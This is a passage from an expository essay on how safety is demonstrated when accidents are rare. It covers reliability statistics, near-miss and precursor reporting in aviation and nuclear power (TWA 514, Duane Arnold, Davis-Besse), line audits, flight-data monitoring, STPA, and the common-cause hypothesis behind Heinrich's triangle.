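| 90% | 7.5 million |
| 95% | none |

If the assessor starts with even odds, the answer is almost the same as under the rule of three. Starting with 90% confidence reduces the flying required from a century to 25 years. The requirement falls because the assessor already believed the conclusion, as the last row shows. Prior evidence can reduce the flying, but somebody has to justify the 90%. Zhao and colleagues suggest looking at how many similar systems, after similar checks, turned out to be free of safety faults in long use. Few industries keep that record. Littlewood and Strigini complained in 2011 that nobody was collecting even the simpler figure of how often a property that engineers had "proved" turned out to be false.

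The less an assessor can justify about their prior beliefs, the more failure-free operation they need to see before making a reliability claim. In *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems*, Salako and Muhammad (2025) considered software that acts only on demand, such as the system that shuts down a reactor. They asked how many demands it must handle without failure before an assessor can be 99% sure that it will handle the next 46. The answer is 4,602 if the assessor starts by treating all failure probabilities as equally likely, but 46,861 if the assessor can justify only a few points on that prior distribution. They conclude that claims of ultra-high reliability still require prior beliefs strong enough to dominate the result.

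### Multiplying commoner steps

Another option is to design the system so that no single part has to be ultra-reliable. Littlewood and Strigini mention British nuclear guidelines that barred anyone from claiming that safety-critical software fails less often than once in 10,000 demands. Two independent safeguards that each fail once in 10,000 demands would together fail once in 100 million, and testing could verify the failure rate of each.

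Analysts can also break an accident into steps that are common enough to study, as nuclear engineers do. Suppose a vehicle strays onto the runway on one landing in 10,000, and the crew would fail to see it one time in 1,000. Multiplying these gives a collision rate of 10⁻⁷ per landing. By the rule of three, supporting the first figure takes 30,000 landings without a stray vehicle, and supporting the second takes 3,000 encounters in which the crew sees the vehicle. But 3,000 real encounters would take 30 million landings, as many as supporting the collision rate directly. The airline saves time only if it can study the second step separately, for instance by staging encounters in a flight simulator.

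The multiplication is also wrong if the steps share a cause. Suppose there is fog at one landing in 100, half of the stray vehicles appear in fog, and crews overlook one vehicle in ten in fog and none otherwise. Both original figures are still correct, but a collision now happens once in 200,000 landings, which is fifty times the rate the multiplication gives.

Butler and Finelli object to a popular design in which three teams write the same program separately and the computer follows the majority. If each version fails once in a million runs and the failures are independent, two or more versions fail together about three times in a trillion runs. John Knight and Nancy Leveson tested the assumption of independence by running 27 versions of a program on a million inputs. The versions failed together far more often than they would have if their failures were independent. Littlewood and Strigini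 suggest that this happens because some inputs are difficult for everyone.

Engineers also cannot simply test whether software versions fail independently in a system that might be ultra-reliable. In Butler and Finelli's example, each version fails once in 100,000 hours, so if failures were independent, joint failures would occur about once in 10 billion hours. If they actually occurred once in 10 million hours, a hundred years of testing would probably show none, and the engineers would conclude that the versions were independent.

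### When the flights are not alike

The rule of three also assumes that flights are independent. If a faulty update or a bad batch of parts can affect many flights at once, those flights are not separate pieces of evidence. In the extreme case where flights succeed or fail in blocks of 1,000, 30 million clean flights count as only 30,000 trials and support an upper bound of about 10⁻⁴ on the accident rate.

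When evidence is weak and runs may be correlated, a clean record can count against a system. *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (2022) describes conditions in which a cautious assessor should become less confident as failure-free runs accumulate. Roughly, a good system whose failures are independent will eventually fail, whereas a worse one whose successes come in long streaks can run almost indefinitely without failing. After enough clean runs, the streaky system better explains the record. This does not happen if the assessor has good grounds for ruling out such streaks.

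The calculations also assume that the system stays the same. Salako and Muhammad cite earlier work showing that when software fails during a test and is repaired, it is more cautious to count the failure and assume the repair changed nothing than to restart the count. Under the simpler of their two calculations, one failure then roughly doubles the number of demands required, from 4,602 to 9,229. Even that could be too few if the repair creates a worse fault.

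The airline would have replaced its aircraft, crews and procedures several times before completing its 30 million flights. If each change is small and engineers understand it well, the earlier flights still provide some evidence about current safety. They provide less when the changes are large, as when manufacturers retrain self-driving cars during road tests or developers replace one AI model with another.

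## The defence of reporting through near misses and precursors

An airline that needs a century of flights to demonstrate its accident rate cannot rely on learning from accidents. Defenders of reporting conclude that a report relevant to accident risk is more valuable now than when crashes were common and investigators had many to study.

Reporting near misses and precursors works only if people learn a lot from a few events. American nuclear engineers calculate how close each event came to a catastrophe. Some airline investigators instead read each report for signs that the company has misunderstood its own operation.

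### The same mountain, six weeks earlier

On 1 December 1974, TWA Flight 514 was approaching Dulles Airport near Washington in cloud and turbulence. After the controller cleared the Boeing 727 for the approach, the crew descended to 1,800 feet. The aircraft hit a mountain in Virginia, 25 nautical miles from the airport, and all 92 people on board died.

The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates American air accidents, reported in *Trans World Airlines, Inc., Boeing 727-231, Berryville, Virginia* (1975) that the captain had seen a minimum altitude of 3,400 feet on the chart but decided it did not apply because he was not on that segment of the route. He did not ask the controller what the crew should do. The NTSB found that another crew had questioned a similar clearance, and that the controller's further instructions led them to accept a radar-guided approach.

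The investigators also learned that a United Airlines crew had nearly crashed at the same place on the same approach six weeks earlier. According to NASA ASRS's *From There to Here, With Your Support* (1996), United had recently invited its crews to report safety problems anonymously, and these pilots reported that the chart was ambiguous. The company alerted its other pilots, and the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) also heard about the incident, but the industry had no accepted way of passing such a warning from one airline to the rest. The Board called it "most unfortunate" that the incident had not led to open reporting and an investigation (reproduced in US Deadly Events' *1974 — Dec 1, TWA Flight 514 Flies into Mt. Weather, VA*).

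In May 1975 the FAA announced a confidential reporting programme under which it would not punish people for what they reported. People find it hard to admit mistakes to the agency that can take away their licences, so the FAA asked NASA to collect and analyse the reports. The FAA funds the programme, called the Aviation Safety Reporting System, and provides the immunity. The system opened in April 1976, and in its first twenty years it processed more than 338,000 reports and issued more than 2,500 alerts, or about one for every 135 reports. Alerts near the end of that period covered problems such as ambiguous taxiway signs in Louisiana and a gyroscope failure in a Boeing 747's autopilot.

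If the United report had reached TWA's pilots, that one report might well have saved 92 lives. But people remember that near miss because a crash followed, and there is no comparable list of near misses that were not followed by one. Airlines in 1974 were also much less safe than they are now. The case shows that a near miss can have exactly the same cause as an accident, but it does not show how often this happens once an industry is ultra-safe.

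### Why a plateau might call for more reports

In *Stuck on a Plateau*, Christopher Hart (2004), who worked at the FAA, drew the opposite conclusion to Amalberti's from much the same facts. Hart observed that the worldwide rate of fatal airline accidents had fallen for about thirty years and then stopped falling. He agreed that accidents in such a system require several things to go wrong together, because backups catch single failures. He concluded that the missing information lay in small events that nobody reported because they did no harm. After an accident, he says, front-line staff too often remark that they "all knew about that problem".

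Hart also wants companies to share what they learn. A hazard that appears once in ten years at one airline would appear about ten times a year among a hundred similar airlines, and one that appears once in a thousand years would appear about once a decade. Pooling reports is therefore a good answer to the complaint that they become scarce, but it does less to answer Amalberti's other complaint, that nobody can recognise a dangerous combination from its harmless parts. Hart assumes that small events are the "building blocks" of accidents, which is a form of the common-cause hypothesis.

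Hart concedes that nobody can prove a safety programme prevented a particular accident, which makes it hard to persuade managers to pay for one. However, he says the first few airlines with such programmes reported immediate savings in operations and maintenance, some of them large, though he gives no figures. If he is right, a report can be worth its cost to the airline even if it never prevents a crash.

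### How the nuclear regulator scores an event

Core damage, in which a reactor's fuel overheats and starts to break up or melt, is so rare that accidents alone give a poor estimate of its frequency. The United States had fewer than 100 power reactors between 2015 and 2024, so ten years without core damage came to less than 1,000 reactor-years. By the rule of three, that record rules out only rates above roughly 3 in 1,000 per reactor-year.

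The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) gets more information from the same years of operation by scoring less serious events. Its Accident Sequence Precursor programme grew out of a review committee's advice in 1978 and the accident at Three Mile Island a year later. The NRC's *Accident Sequence Precursor Program Summary Description* (2024) describes the method.

Nuclear plants have to report certain failures to the NRC. Engineers at Idaho National Laboratory compare 100 to 200 reports a year with a list of criteria, such as a loss of power from the grid or the failure of an emergency pump, and discard about 85%. They can also keep any event that they judge, from experience, could have led to core damage.

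An NRC analyst then checks what else was out of action at the time. Suppose an emergency generator fails its monthly test, and engineers find that it had been broken since the previous test. If the plant had taken its other generator out of service for five days that month, it had no working emergency generator for those five days, and nobody knew. This search partly answers Amalberti's worry about combinations, because the analyst puts together faults that looked minor separately. But analysts look back no more than a year, and plants don't usually have to report the failure of only one of several parallel safeguards.

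For the events that still look serious, the analyst uses the NRC's computer model of that plant. The model branches at each safeguard, according to whether it works or fails. If grid power fails, for example, the first branch might be whether the generators start, and the next whether the pumps run. Each branch has a probability, and some paths end in core damage. The analyst marks the equipment that failed in the event as failed, but generally leaves the equipment that worked at its usual chance of failing, since it might not work next time. The model then calculates the conditional probability of core damage, which is the chance that an event like this one would have gone on to damage the core.

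When equipment is broken but nothing happens that would require it, the analyst calculates how much the fault added to the risk while it lasted. If a plant's risk of core damage is normally 1 in 100,000 a year and a broken generator raises it to 5 in 100,000, three months with the generator broken adds (5 − 1)/100,000 × 0.25, or 1 in 100,000, to the probability of core damage.

An event counts as a precursor if its score is at least 10⁻⁶, or one in a million. If a plant's score for a standard loss of cooling is already above 10⁻⁶, the threshold is higher for events that disturb the reactor, such as a loss of grid power. This stops routine shutdowns from filling the list. A precursor is "important" if it scores at least 10⁻⁴ and "significant" if it scores at least 10⁻³, and the NRC reports significant precursors to Congress.

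### A storm in Iowa

On 10 August 2020 a line of thunderstorms hit the Duane Arnold nuclear plant in Iowa, with winds that may have reached 130 miles an hour. The storm damaged all six of the plant's connections to the grid, and the reactor shut down automatically. Both emergency generators supplied power for about 25 hours, until operators restored a grid connection. During the night, debris clogged a strainer in one generator's cooling water system, and an operator opened a bypass. The reactor core was unharmed.

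NRC's *Final ASP Analysis* (2021) shows how the analysts turned this into a calculation.

| What happened | What the analysts put into the model |
|---|---|
| The plant lost all grid power | Loss of grid power set to certain, and all other initiating events to zero |
| One strainer clogged | That strainer set to failed |
| The diesel fire pump was in maintenance | Pump unavailable, but operators could restore it within an hour |
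| Grid power stayed off for most of a day | All chances of recovering it within 12 hours set to failed |
| Both emergency generators ran | Their ordinary chance of failing kept |

The calculated probability was 8 × 10⁻⁴, or about 1 in 1,250, more than 400 times this plant's threshold of 1.8 × 10⁻⁶. The largest contributor, at about 35% of the total, was a sequence in which both generators and both high-pressure cooling pumps fail and nobody restores power within half an hour.

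The NRC put the 90% range at 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 500, but some modelling choices matter more than that range suggests. The analysts assumed that operators could use portable generators and pumps kept for emergencies. Without that equipment, the score rises almost tenfold, to 1 in 130. If operators were five times as likely to make mistakes using it, the score would more than double. Either change would make the event "significant". The score is therefore useful for separating a dangerous event from a trivial one, but it is too imprecise to distinguish a chance of 1 in 1,250 from one of 1 in 900.

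NRC's *Public Meeting on Risk Insights Associated with DAEC Derecho* notes that the event's risk was comparatively high even though the emergency systems kept working and inspectors recorded no violations, so a search for broken rules would have missed it. Amalberti says reporting fails for events like this, in which nobody makes a serious error, yet the NRC's analysts recognised this one as serious. In NRC's *Summary of Risk Analysis Results and Insights*, staff estimated what a similar storm would do at eight plants of various designs. The NRC then sent the lessons to the industry in *IN 2021-03* (2021).

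Precursors are now scarce at US nuclear plants. *Accident Sequence Precursor Program 2024 Annual Report* (Hunter, 2025) counts 165 plant reports in 2024, fewer than two per reactor. The first screening removed 141, and nine of the other 24 were precursors. The NRC added a tenth after inspecting a generator failure for which there was no plant report. The 74 precursors from 2015 to 2024 are the lowest ten-year total in the programme's history.

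Two of those 74 precursors account for about 65% of their combined risk. A typical precursor contributes very little, and a regulator who watched only the yearly count could miss most of the danger. The lower-risk precursors are still useful in groups. Hunter reports that emergency generators were involved in 16 precursors over the latest three years, which equals the highest number on record. The industry can investigate that trend while the generators' failures still have minor consequences.

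### Davis-Besse and Three Mile Island

The history of Three Mile Island is a harder test of this kind of scoring, because an accident really did follow a similar event.

On 24 September 1977 a false signal at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio cut the water to one of its steam generators, which carry heat away from the reactor. Pressure in the reactor's cooling system rose. According to NRC's *Half-trip of SFRCS Causes RCS Pressure Rise at Davis-Besse 1*, a relief valve opened and closed nine times and then stuck open. Cooling water escaped and the pressure dropped until the remaining water was at boiling point. Steam forming in the system pushed water up into the tank below the valve, so the gauge there showed the system was full when it was losing water. The operators shut off the emergency pumps. It took them about 25 minutes to realise that the relief valve was open and to stop the leak by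 closing a second valve.

Eighteen months later, the same kind of valve stuck open at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania, in a reactor also made by Babcock & Wilcox. Mike Derivan, who had been the shift supervisor at Davis-Besse, looks back on both events in *TMI Operators Took Actions They Were Trained to Take*. The operators at Three Mile Island also trusted the misleading gauge and cut back the emergency water, but their leak went on for more than two hours, and much of the core melted. Davis-Besse had been running at less than a tenth of full power, so there was far less heat to remove from its fuel.

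People at Babcock & Wilcox had understood the danger. According to Devanney's opinionated account, *A Little Background*, an engineer named Joe Kelly circulated a memo in November 1977 proposing that the company warn its customers. A colleague in the department responsible for operator training replied that the Davis-Besse operators had done the right thing. Bert Dunn, who was in charge of emergency cooling, wrote a stronger memo in February 1978. The company had still not sent new instructions to the plants when the accident happened.

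As with the United crew's warning, somebody had seen the danger and written it down. A second report of a stuck valve might have helped Kelly win the argument, but it was more urgent for somebody to act on the first.

The NRC later gave the Davis-Besse event a score of 10⁻³, which is tied for the lowest among the eleven entries on its list of significant precursors from that event up to the accident at Three Mile Island. Of these events, the one at Davis-Besse most closely resembled the accident. The highest score, 0.3, went to an event at the Rancho Seco plant in California, where a power supply for instruments failed and the steam generators boiled dry.

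If the eleven scores are right and the events were independent, together they imply about a one in three chance of at least one core-damage accident. That would have been an excellent general warning while the accident count was still zero. But the NRC calculated the scores afterwards, they are rough, and Rancho Seco accounts for most of the total. Nobody could have used them to identify the stuck valve and the misleading gauge, which Kelly and Dunn found by asking why trained operators had turned off the water.

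### One report as a clue

Carl Macrae, a British researcher on safety in organisations, watched airline safety investigators handle a steady flow of reports about mostly minor events, and described their work in *Close Calls* (2014). In his account, they looked for places where an event did not fit what the airline thought it knew, and used those gaps in understanding to decide what to investigate. They did not treat the reports as a sample for estimating how often something happens.

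An analyst who treats the report of the van on the foggy runway as a sample asks how many vans enter runways each year. One of Macrae's investigators would be more interested in the warning lights, which had been out for a week although everyone at the airport presumably believed that somebody checked them daily. Either nobody was checking them or the check did not lead to a repair, and the same could be true of other equipment that nobody has reported.

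Reporting near misses and precursors largely avoids the statistical problem, because one event can show that a belief is false. The Davis-Besse incident showed that trained operators could mistake a leaking reactor for a full one, and no number of uneventful reactor-years could have disproved that.

Macrae's study is good evidence of how skilled investigators think, but it does not measure how many accidents they prevent. The approach also depends on somebody noticing and reporting a mismatch, which the mechanic who greased the MD-80's jackscrew had no reason to do.

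### Attending to weak signals

In the 1980s, a group at the University of California, Berkeley, led by Todd La Porte, Karlene Roberts and Gene Rochlin, began studying organisations that did dangerous work with surprisingly few accidents. They spent time on aircraft carriers, in air traffic control and at a nuclear plant. Karl Weick and Kathleen Sutcliffe drew on this research in *Managing the Unexpected* (2001), which lists a preoccupation with failure as the first habit of "high-reliability organisations".

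An often retold story in this literature is about a sailor on an aircraft carrier who lost a tool on the flight deck and reported it. A loose tool can wreck a jet engine, so the crew sent airborne planes to land elsewhere while they searched for it. The next day the commander praised the sailor in front of everyone.

One reason for such behaviour is that a problem is easier to fix early, when it gives only faint signs. By the time it is obvious, there may be little anyone can do. Another reason is that people who have gone years without an accident start to trust their defences, cut the spare staff and explain oddities away. An ultra-safe company has had more of those years than anyone else, so on this view it most needs small reminders that things can go wrong. Weick and Sutcliffe also warn against classifying a strange event as a familiar one too quickly, which is roughly what happened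 with Kelly's memo.

Scott Sagan tested these ideas against the history of American nuclear weapons in *The Limits of Safety* (1993) and was much less hopeful. He found a series of close calls that officials had played down or taken as proof that the safeguards worked. The Berkeley group had also chosen organisations with good records, so its studies don't show how many others had the same habits and failed anyway.

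Following up weak signals also takes a lot of work, because most of them do not indicate a serious hazard. Suppose that 10 reports in 10,000 point to a serious hidden hazard. Analysts recognise 9 of these, but also flag 5% of the harmless reports, or about 500. They must then carry out about 57 investigations for every real hazard they find. An airline might gladly accept that workload to avoid losing an aircraft, provided it has enough investigators.

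### Accident paths missing from the model

The NRC's method uses a computer model that can assign a probability only to accident paths somebody has put into it, so an event on an unknown path may get a low score or no score at all. This is a serious weakness if accidents in very safe systems come from combinations that nobody has thought of.

The programme's own records support it. In 1975 an engineer at the Browns Ferry plant in Alabama used a candle to look for air leaks and started a fire that knocked out one reactor's emergency cooling. The NRC scored the fire at 0.4, higher than Rancho Seco. Yet in 2024 most of its plant models still left out internal fires, internal floods, or both, and analysts had to judge those risks separately. The NRC finished adding earthquakes to the models in 2017 and added high winds in 2020, the year of the Iowa storm.

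Known paths can also be wrong. The analysts who studied that storm had to add the option of bypassing the clogged strainer, which the standard model did not include. They also had to judge how likely debris was to clog both strainers together, and put this at about one in eight clogging events.

Correcting the models is one of the programme's stated purposes, so each odd event can improve the scoring of the next one. This is a reasonable reply, but it works only if somebody keeps the odd event. The Idaho reviewers' freedom to retain anything that worries them is therefore more important than it looks, because it gives a person a chance to notice what the model leaves out, much as Macrae's investigators do.

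### Two million reports a year

Health care followed aviation's example on a large scale. Hart cites an American report from 2000 that estimated medical mistakes might kill as many as 98,000 people a year and urged hospitals to collect and analyse near misses. England's National Health Service opened a national reporting system in 2003, and by the end of the 2010s staff were filing about two million reports a year.

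Reading each of those for fifteen minutes would take half a million hours, or the working year of about 300 people, before anyone investigated or repaired anything. Macrae argued in *The problem with incident reporting* (2016) that health services had learned the wrong lesson from airlines by concentrating on collecting large numbers of reports and putting too little into investigating the important ones and making changes.

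Voluntary reporting missed nearly all the cases in the study of drug events, so a hospital could receive more reports than it can handle and still not hear about most of the harm. Pressing staff to report everything would produce more reports, but not necessarily of the events that matter.

This failure gives little support to Amalberti's argument. More reports add little value because hospitals lack the people to select, investigate and act on them, not because accidents have become rare.

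Defenders of precursor reporting cannot promise that it will work as well in hospitals as in nuclear power. The NRC's engineers can discard 85% of their reports at the first reading because they understand in detail how a reactor core can melt. Nobody understands in comparable detail all the ways a hospital can harm a patient, so hospital staff have to judge which reports matter, and two million a year is far too many to judge well.

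## The proposal to study normal operation and hazards instead of incidents

When useful incidents are scarce, Amalberti proposes pruning the rules and accepting that safety has a limit. Other researchers agree with much of his diagnosis but think there is better evidence in ordinary work, when nothing goes wrong, or in the system's design.

### Learning from the 9,999

In *Implementing resilient health care* (2018), the safety scientist Erik Hollnagel argued that to manage safety properly, people must understand what happens when nothing goes wrong. Safety-I is his name for the usual aim of having as few things as possible go wrong. His alternative aim, Safety-II, is to have as many things as possible go right.

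EUROCONTROL's *From Safety-I to Safety-II* (2022) applies the idea to air traffic control, which the organisation coordinates across Europe. If one operation in 10,000 fails, safety departments study that one and ignore the other 9,999. The imbalance is far greater in commercial aviation, where the white paper puts the chance of being in a fatal accident at 1.4 × 10⁻⁷ per flight, or about one in seven million.

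The proposal rests on the claim that work succeeds because people constantly adjust what they do. Procedures never fit the conditions exactly, so people have to make up for missing time, materials or information. Their adjustments usually work, but now and then several combine badly. Suppose that drivers at the foggy airport had always ignored the red lights and looked out for aircraft before crossing. An investigator who knew only about the foggy morning would blame the broken lights, and would have to watch the drivers on clear mornings to learn that repairing the lights would change nothing.

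If accidents are made of ordinary ingredients, as Amalberti thinks, ordinary work is the place to look for them.

EUROCONTROL also wants organisations to choose what to study by how often it happens rather than how severe it is, because frequent events are easier to understand and change, and many small improvements may add up to more than one large one. That may be true of delays and minor injuries, but it is poor advice for preventing catastrophes, because it would lead a railway to study frequent, minor faults such as burnt-out light bulbs.

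EUROCONTROL presents Safety-II as an addition to existing practice, not a replacement. It concedes that data on what goes right are hard to find and that there are few models and even fewer methods for studying it. One such method is Hollnagel's Functional Resonance Analysis Method, in which analysts describe a system's essential functions and how each might vary. Critics also dislike the wider philosophy. *The Emperor has no clothes* (2022), a position paper, quotes a description of that philosophy as operating as close as possible to the boundaries of failure, and objects that this is the opposite of defence in depth.

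In health care the objection is more practical. Carson-Stevens, Donaldson and Sheikh (2018), in *The Rise of Patient Safety-II*, agree that hospitals should learn from good care, but point out that many of the incident reports they already hold have never been analysed. At a failure rate of one in 10,000, recording every success would add 9,999 records for each failure, so anyone studying successes has to take a sample.

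### An observer in the cockpit

Airlines were sampling ordinary flights before Hollnagel's term became popular. *The Line Operations Safety Audit Program* (Ma, Pedigo and colleagues, 2011) traces the method, known as LOSA, to work that began at the University of Texas in 1991. Delta Air Lines wanted to know whether its three-day course in crew teamwork changed what pilots did on real flights.

In an audit, a trained observer, usually a pilot from the same airline, sits in the spare cockpit seat on a scheduled flight. The observer records the threats the crew faces (such as a thunderstorm or a mistake by the loaders), the errors the crew makes, and how the crew deals with each. The observer also notes whether the aircraft ends up in an unsafe state, such as an unstable approach, in which its speed or path is wrong shortly before landing. Crews may refuse an observer, and the form has no space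 for names or flight numbers. Before anyone analyses the data, a panel checks the observers' coding against the airline's procedures.

Observers find errors on almost every flight. *Drawing the Line* (Darby, 2012) reports that when IranAir audited 132 flights, observers recorded at least one error on 94% of them and an average of 5.7 errors per flight. They also counted 2.2 threats per flight, compared with 4.9 at the Australian airline Regional Express (AeroSafety World, 2007), though the two teams may have counted different things. Klinect, Murray and colleagues (2003), who helped develop the audit method, considered the number of threats and errors less important than how crews manage them. An audit can therefore measure people's ability to catch their own errors, which Amalberti considered a better predictor of accidents than the error rate.

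Pilots seldom report an error they corrected at once or a procedure that everyone works around. The FAA's *Line Operations Safety Audits* (2006) gives the example of a spoken check during descent. If 5% of crews get it wrong, those crews may have a problem, but if 50% do, the procedure is probably at fault.

Continental Airlines found a fault of this kind in 1996. Its pilots were not flying approaches uniformly because the company's standards were ambiguous. It rewrote them, and an audit in 2000 found 59% fewer approaches that broke the standard. In a later audit of Continental's mechanics, an observer noticed that disabling the movable panels on the front of a Boeing 767's wing took three hours and a 37-page procedure. The airline cut the procedure to two pages and the job to less than an hour.

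An observer in the hangar could also have seen the mechanic with the head lamp greasing an MD-80's jackscrew at night, but might not have thought it important. The FAA recommends that 10 to 20% of observers come from other airlines, because an airline's own staff often stop noticing familiar threats.

Audits can find common conditions but are likely to miss rare ones. The FAA's guideline is at least 50 observations for each type of aircraft. A confusing chart carried on one flight in 50 has a 64% chance of appearing at least once in 50 observations. If a van strays onto the runway at one landing in 10,000, the chance of seeing it in the same number of observations is 0.5%. Pilots' reports cover all 300,000 of the hypothetical airline's flights, though unevenly, so they are much more likely to include the van.

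An audit takes 6 to 12 months from planning to final report, and the FAA suggests repeating it every three years. Observers need about five days of training. The results are worthless if pilots suspect that managers are spying on them and put on what the FAA calls an "angel" performance.

It is hard to tell how much safer audits make flying. At IranAir, unstable approaches fell from 11.5% of flights in the first audit to 5% in the second. That is about 15 flights and 6 flights, so chance could account for much of the difference. The share of flights on which pilots failed to cross-check fell from 59% to 20%, which is too large a drop to be luck. But the airline had sent its pilots memos about the first audit, so they had a good idea what the observers would look for.

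The evidence closest to actual harm comes from ramp operations. Ma and colleagues compared two Continental stations that had the same safety programmes, except that one added audits of its ramp workers in 2007. From 2006 to 2009, aircraft damage caused by human error per 10,000 departures fell by 61% at the audited station and by 43% at the other. This is encouraging, but the study covered only two stations, the audits were not randomly assigned, and the audited station started with the better record.

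The comparison was possible only because dented aircraft are common. No single airline flies enough to show that audits prevent crashes, so the case for audits rests on measures such as unstable approaches. If unstable approaches and crashes have largely different causes, the improvement at Continental is little evidence about catastrophic risk, so studying normal flights still depends on the common-cause hypothesis.

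### A record of every flight

Flight-data monitoring covers every flight and does not require an observer. A recorder on the aircraft stores measurements such as speed, altitude and engine settings. After the flight, software compares them with limits the airline set and flags each "exceedance", such as flying too fast near the ground. In the United States, this monitoring is called Flight Operational Quality Assurance.

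Flight recorders capture an exceedance even if the pilots forget to report it or choose not to. If a dangerous descent happens on one flight in 10,000, the invented airline's recorders will capture about 30 a year. If its pilots reported only 4% of them, the share of drug events that staff reported in the hospital study, managers would hear of about one a year.

The recorder captures only what its sensors measure. Helmreich, Klinect and Wilhelm (1999) observe in *Models of threat, error, and CRM in flight operations* that flight data are a reliable guide to what happened but not to why. They can show that an aircraft descended late, but not that the chart was confusing or the captain tired. The recorder also did not measure the wear on Flight 261's jackscrew. Even for what is measured, somebody has to choose the limits that trigger an alert. The TWA crew that hit the mountain in 1974 had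 descended deliberately to 1,800 feet, and software would not have flagged this unless it also compared the aircraft's altitude with the ground or the chart.

IranAir's auditors considered recorders expensive for what they yield, but they gave no figures and were recommending a rival method. The benefits an airline can show from recorders, as from audits, are more modest than preventing a crash. For example, if an audit leads to new limits for approaches, the airline can use recorders to check every day whether crews keep to them.

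Automatic recording refutes the simplest version of the diminishing-returns argument, that safe systems run out of data. It also removes one reason reports are unrepresentative, because people no longer choose which events to disclose.

The proposal helps much less with Amalberti's main difficulty, recognising a deadly combination of conditions among harmless ones. Suppose the analyst with 200 conditions to track searches the recordings with a test that wrongly flags one harmless combination in a thousand. The 19,900 pairs will produce about 20 false alarms, which a small team could investigate, but the combinations of four will produce about 65,000. Even when a danger is known, someone has to act on it. Records of close approaches near Washington did not prevent the collision there in 2025.

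For combinations, then, recording mostly moves the problem from collecting data to interpreting them. But it also makes individual reports more useful. If the airlines of 1974 had kept and shared such recordings, analysts could have learned from the United crew's warning about the chart why crews might descend too early, then searched every approach to Dulles and counted how many had. The marginal value of a report can therefore rise as the other data improve, even in an industry where accidents have become very rare.

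### Starting from the design

To interpret a recording, an analyst needs some idea of what would be dangerous. In *Safety-III*, Nancy Leveson (2026), an engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, proposes working this out from a system's design, before the system has any history. Her method is called System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA).

Analysts first agree on the losses they want to prevent, such as deaths in a collision. They then list the hazards, which are system states that can lead to those losses, such as a vehicle on the runway while an aircraft is landing. Next they draw a diagram showing who or what controls each part of the system and what information each controller gets back. For each instruction in the diagram, they consider what would happen if it were missing, wrongly given, badly timed, or ended too late or too soon. Finally, they work out how each unsafe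 case could arise and change the design to prevent it.

At the foggy airport, controllers in the tower direct the van through radio clearances, and the red lights are a further control. An analyst would ask how the controllers would find out if the lights failed. If they couldn't, the analyst has found a serious weakness before any van has strayed onto the runway or anybody could have filed a report.

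The method also covers accidents in which no part fails, whereas older techniques often examine the failure of one component at a time. Leveson regards many modern accidents as failures of control, in which people and machines each behave as designers expected but interact dangerously.

The best remedy is to make the hazard impossible. Hospital staff sometimes connect a tube to the wrong line, and incompatible connectors prevent this more reliably than warnings do. But universal connectors are cheaper and more convenient. Analyzing hazards also requires specialists, and changes cost more once the system is in use.

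The proposal also depends on what the analysts know about the work. Leveson describes a real case in which a hospital nurse did not give a patient a drug before an operation. The drug had never been necessary for similar operations, but this procedure was new, and everyone involved thought somebody else was responsible for it. Investigators using her approach found faults in the handover, the electronic record and the way the hospital introduced new procedures. They did so only after the third such event, although in principle the analysis needed no incidents.

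### Leveson's quarrel with Safety-II

Leveson (2020), in *Safety III*, calls Safety-II "a giant step backward". She says that Safety-I, as Hollnagel describes it, is a straw man, because preventing accidents in advance has been the main work of safety engineers for decades. Hospitals do not wait for an infection before sterilising their instruments. She has a good case, and EUROCONTROL's own example supports it. EUROCONTROL describes Safety-I as reactive, yet the official definition of safety it quotes includes "a continuing process of hazard identification".

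She also objects that "going right" is too vague to guide anyone. A chemical plant can meet its production target every day while it poisons the surrounding land. Repeated success can also make a system look safer than it is. Operators used the Therac-25, a radiation therapy machine, hundreds of times before a design flaw caused it to give a patient a massive overdose.

Leveson is less convincing when she says investigators already know that things usually go right because somebody trained the people and designed the equipment. Continental's managers wrote the approach standards themselves but did not know that pilots found them ambiguous. The good practices she describes include audits, aviation reporting systems and event reports from nuclear plants, all of which are used to check whether the designers' assumptions hold in use. She also grants that a few aspects of Safety-II may be useful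 in limited ways.

Her evidence about accident rates has the same weakness as her opponents'. She credits systems engineering for the large fall in aviation accidents, but airlines were also collecting reports, reading flight data and auditing crews during much of that period. She says that organisations which followed the principles of high-reliability theory "religiously" had some of the worst accidents of recent decades. These examples are selected by outcome, as were the successful organisations that the Berkeley researchers studied.

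One of her arguments against learning from success also supports incident reporting. Following the Danish engineer Jens Rasmussen, she says that people under pressure to be efficient drift towards the limits of safe operation and usually discover those limits only by crossing them. In a near miss, a crew crosses a limit but nobody dies. If nobody reports it, the next crew may have to discover the same limit by crossing it too.

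## Do minor incidents have the same causes as major accidents?

An airline can learn about crashes from near misses and unstable approaches only if crashes have the same causes. People who run reporting systems often treat this as settled. For example, the International Railway Safety Council's *Role of accident investigation at a time of improving railway safety* (2018) assumes that near misses and accidents have the same underlying causes. Dekker and Pitzer call this idea, known as the common-cause hypothesis, a myth with little or no empirical support. Researchers have tested it several times, but many of the tests measured something else.

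### Heinrich's triangle

H. W. Heinrich proposed the hypothesis in *Industrial Accident Prevention* (1931). He estimated from insurance claims that of every 330 accidents that could hurt someone, 300 injure nobody, 29 cause a minor injury and 1 causes a major injury.

Wright (2002), in *The analysis of UK railway accidents and incidents*, traces how later writers interpreted Heinrich's ratio, which was for accidents of the same kind that happened to the same person. A later study by Bird combined many kinds of accident from 297 companies and found 600 harmless incidents for each serious injury. West German records suggested 70,000 near accidents for each death. The ratio depends heavily on the type of work. Railway maintenance workers, for instance, tend to have either a near miss or a fatal accident.

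People have read two claims into the triangle. One is that the ratio is fixed, so a company that halves its harmless accidents will also halve its major injuries. The other, the common-cause hypothesis, is that minor and major accidents have the same causes, and luck and circumstances decide how bad the outcome is. Heinrich believed both in 1931. He had sorted 50,000 accidents by cause, apparently on his own and with only one cause for each, and found much the same mix of causes at every level of severity. Later editions of his book omitted this analysis without explanation, and the 1980 edition, written with two co-authors, rejected the common-cause hypothesis.

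Wright mainly argues that neither claim implies the other. Suppose a distracted driver takes a train past a red signal. At some signals the track layout keeps other trains out of the way, but at others the same mistake can end in a collision. If the railway improved the layout everywhere, a smaller share of these mistakes would end in collisions, so the ratio would change even though drivers were distracted for the same reasons as before.

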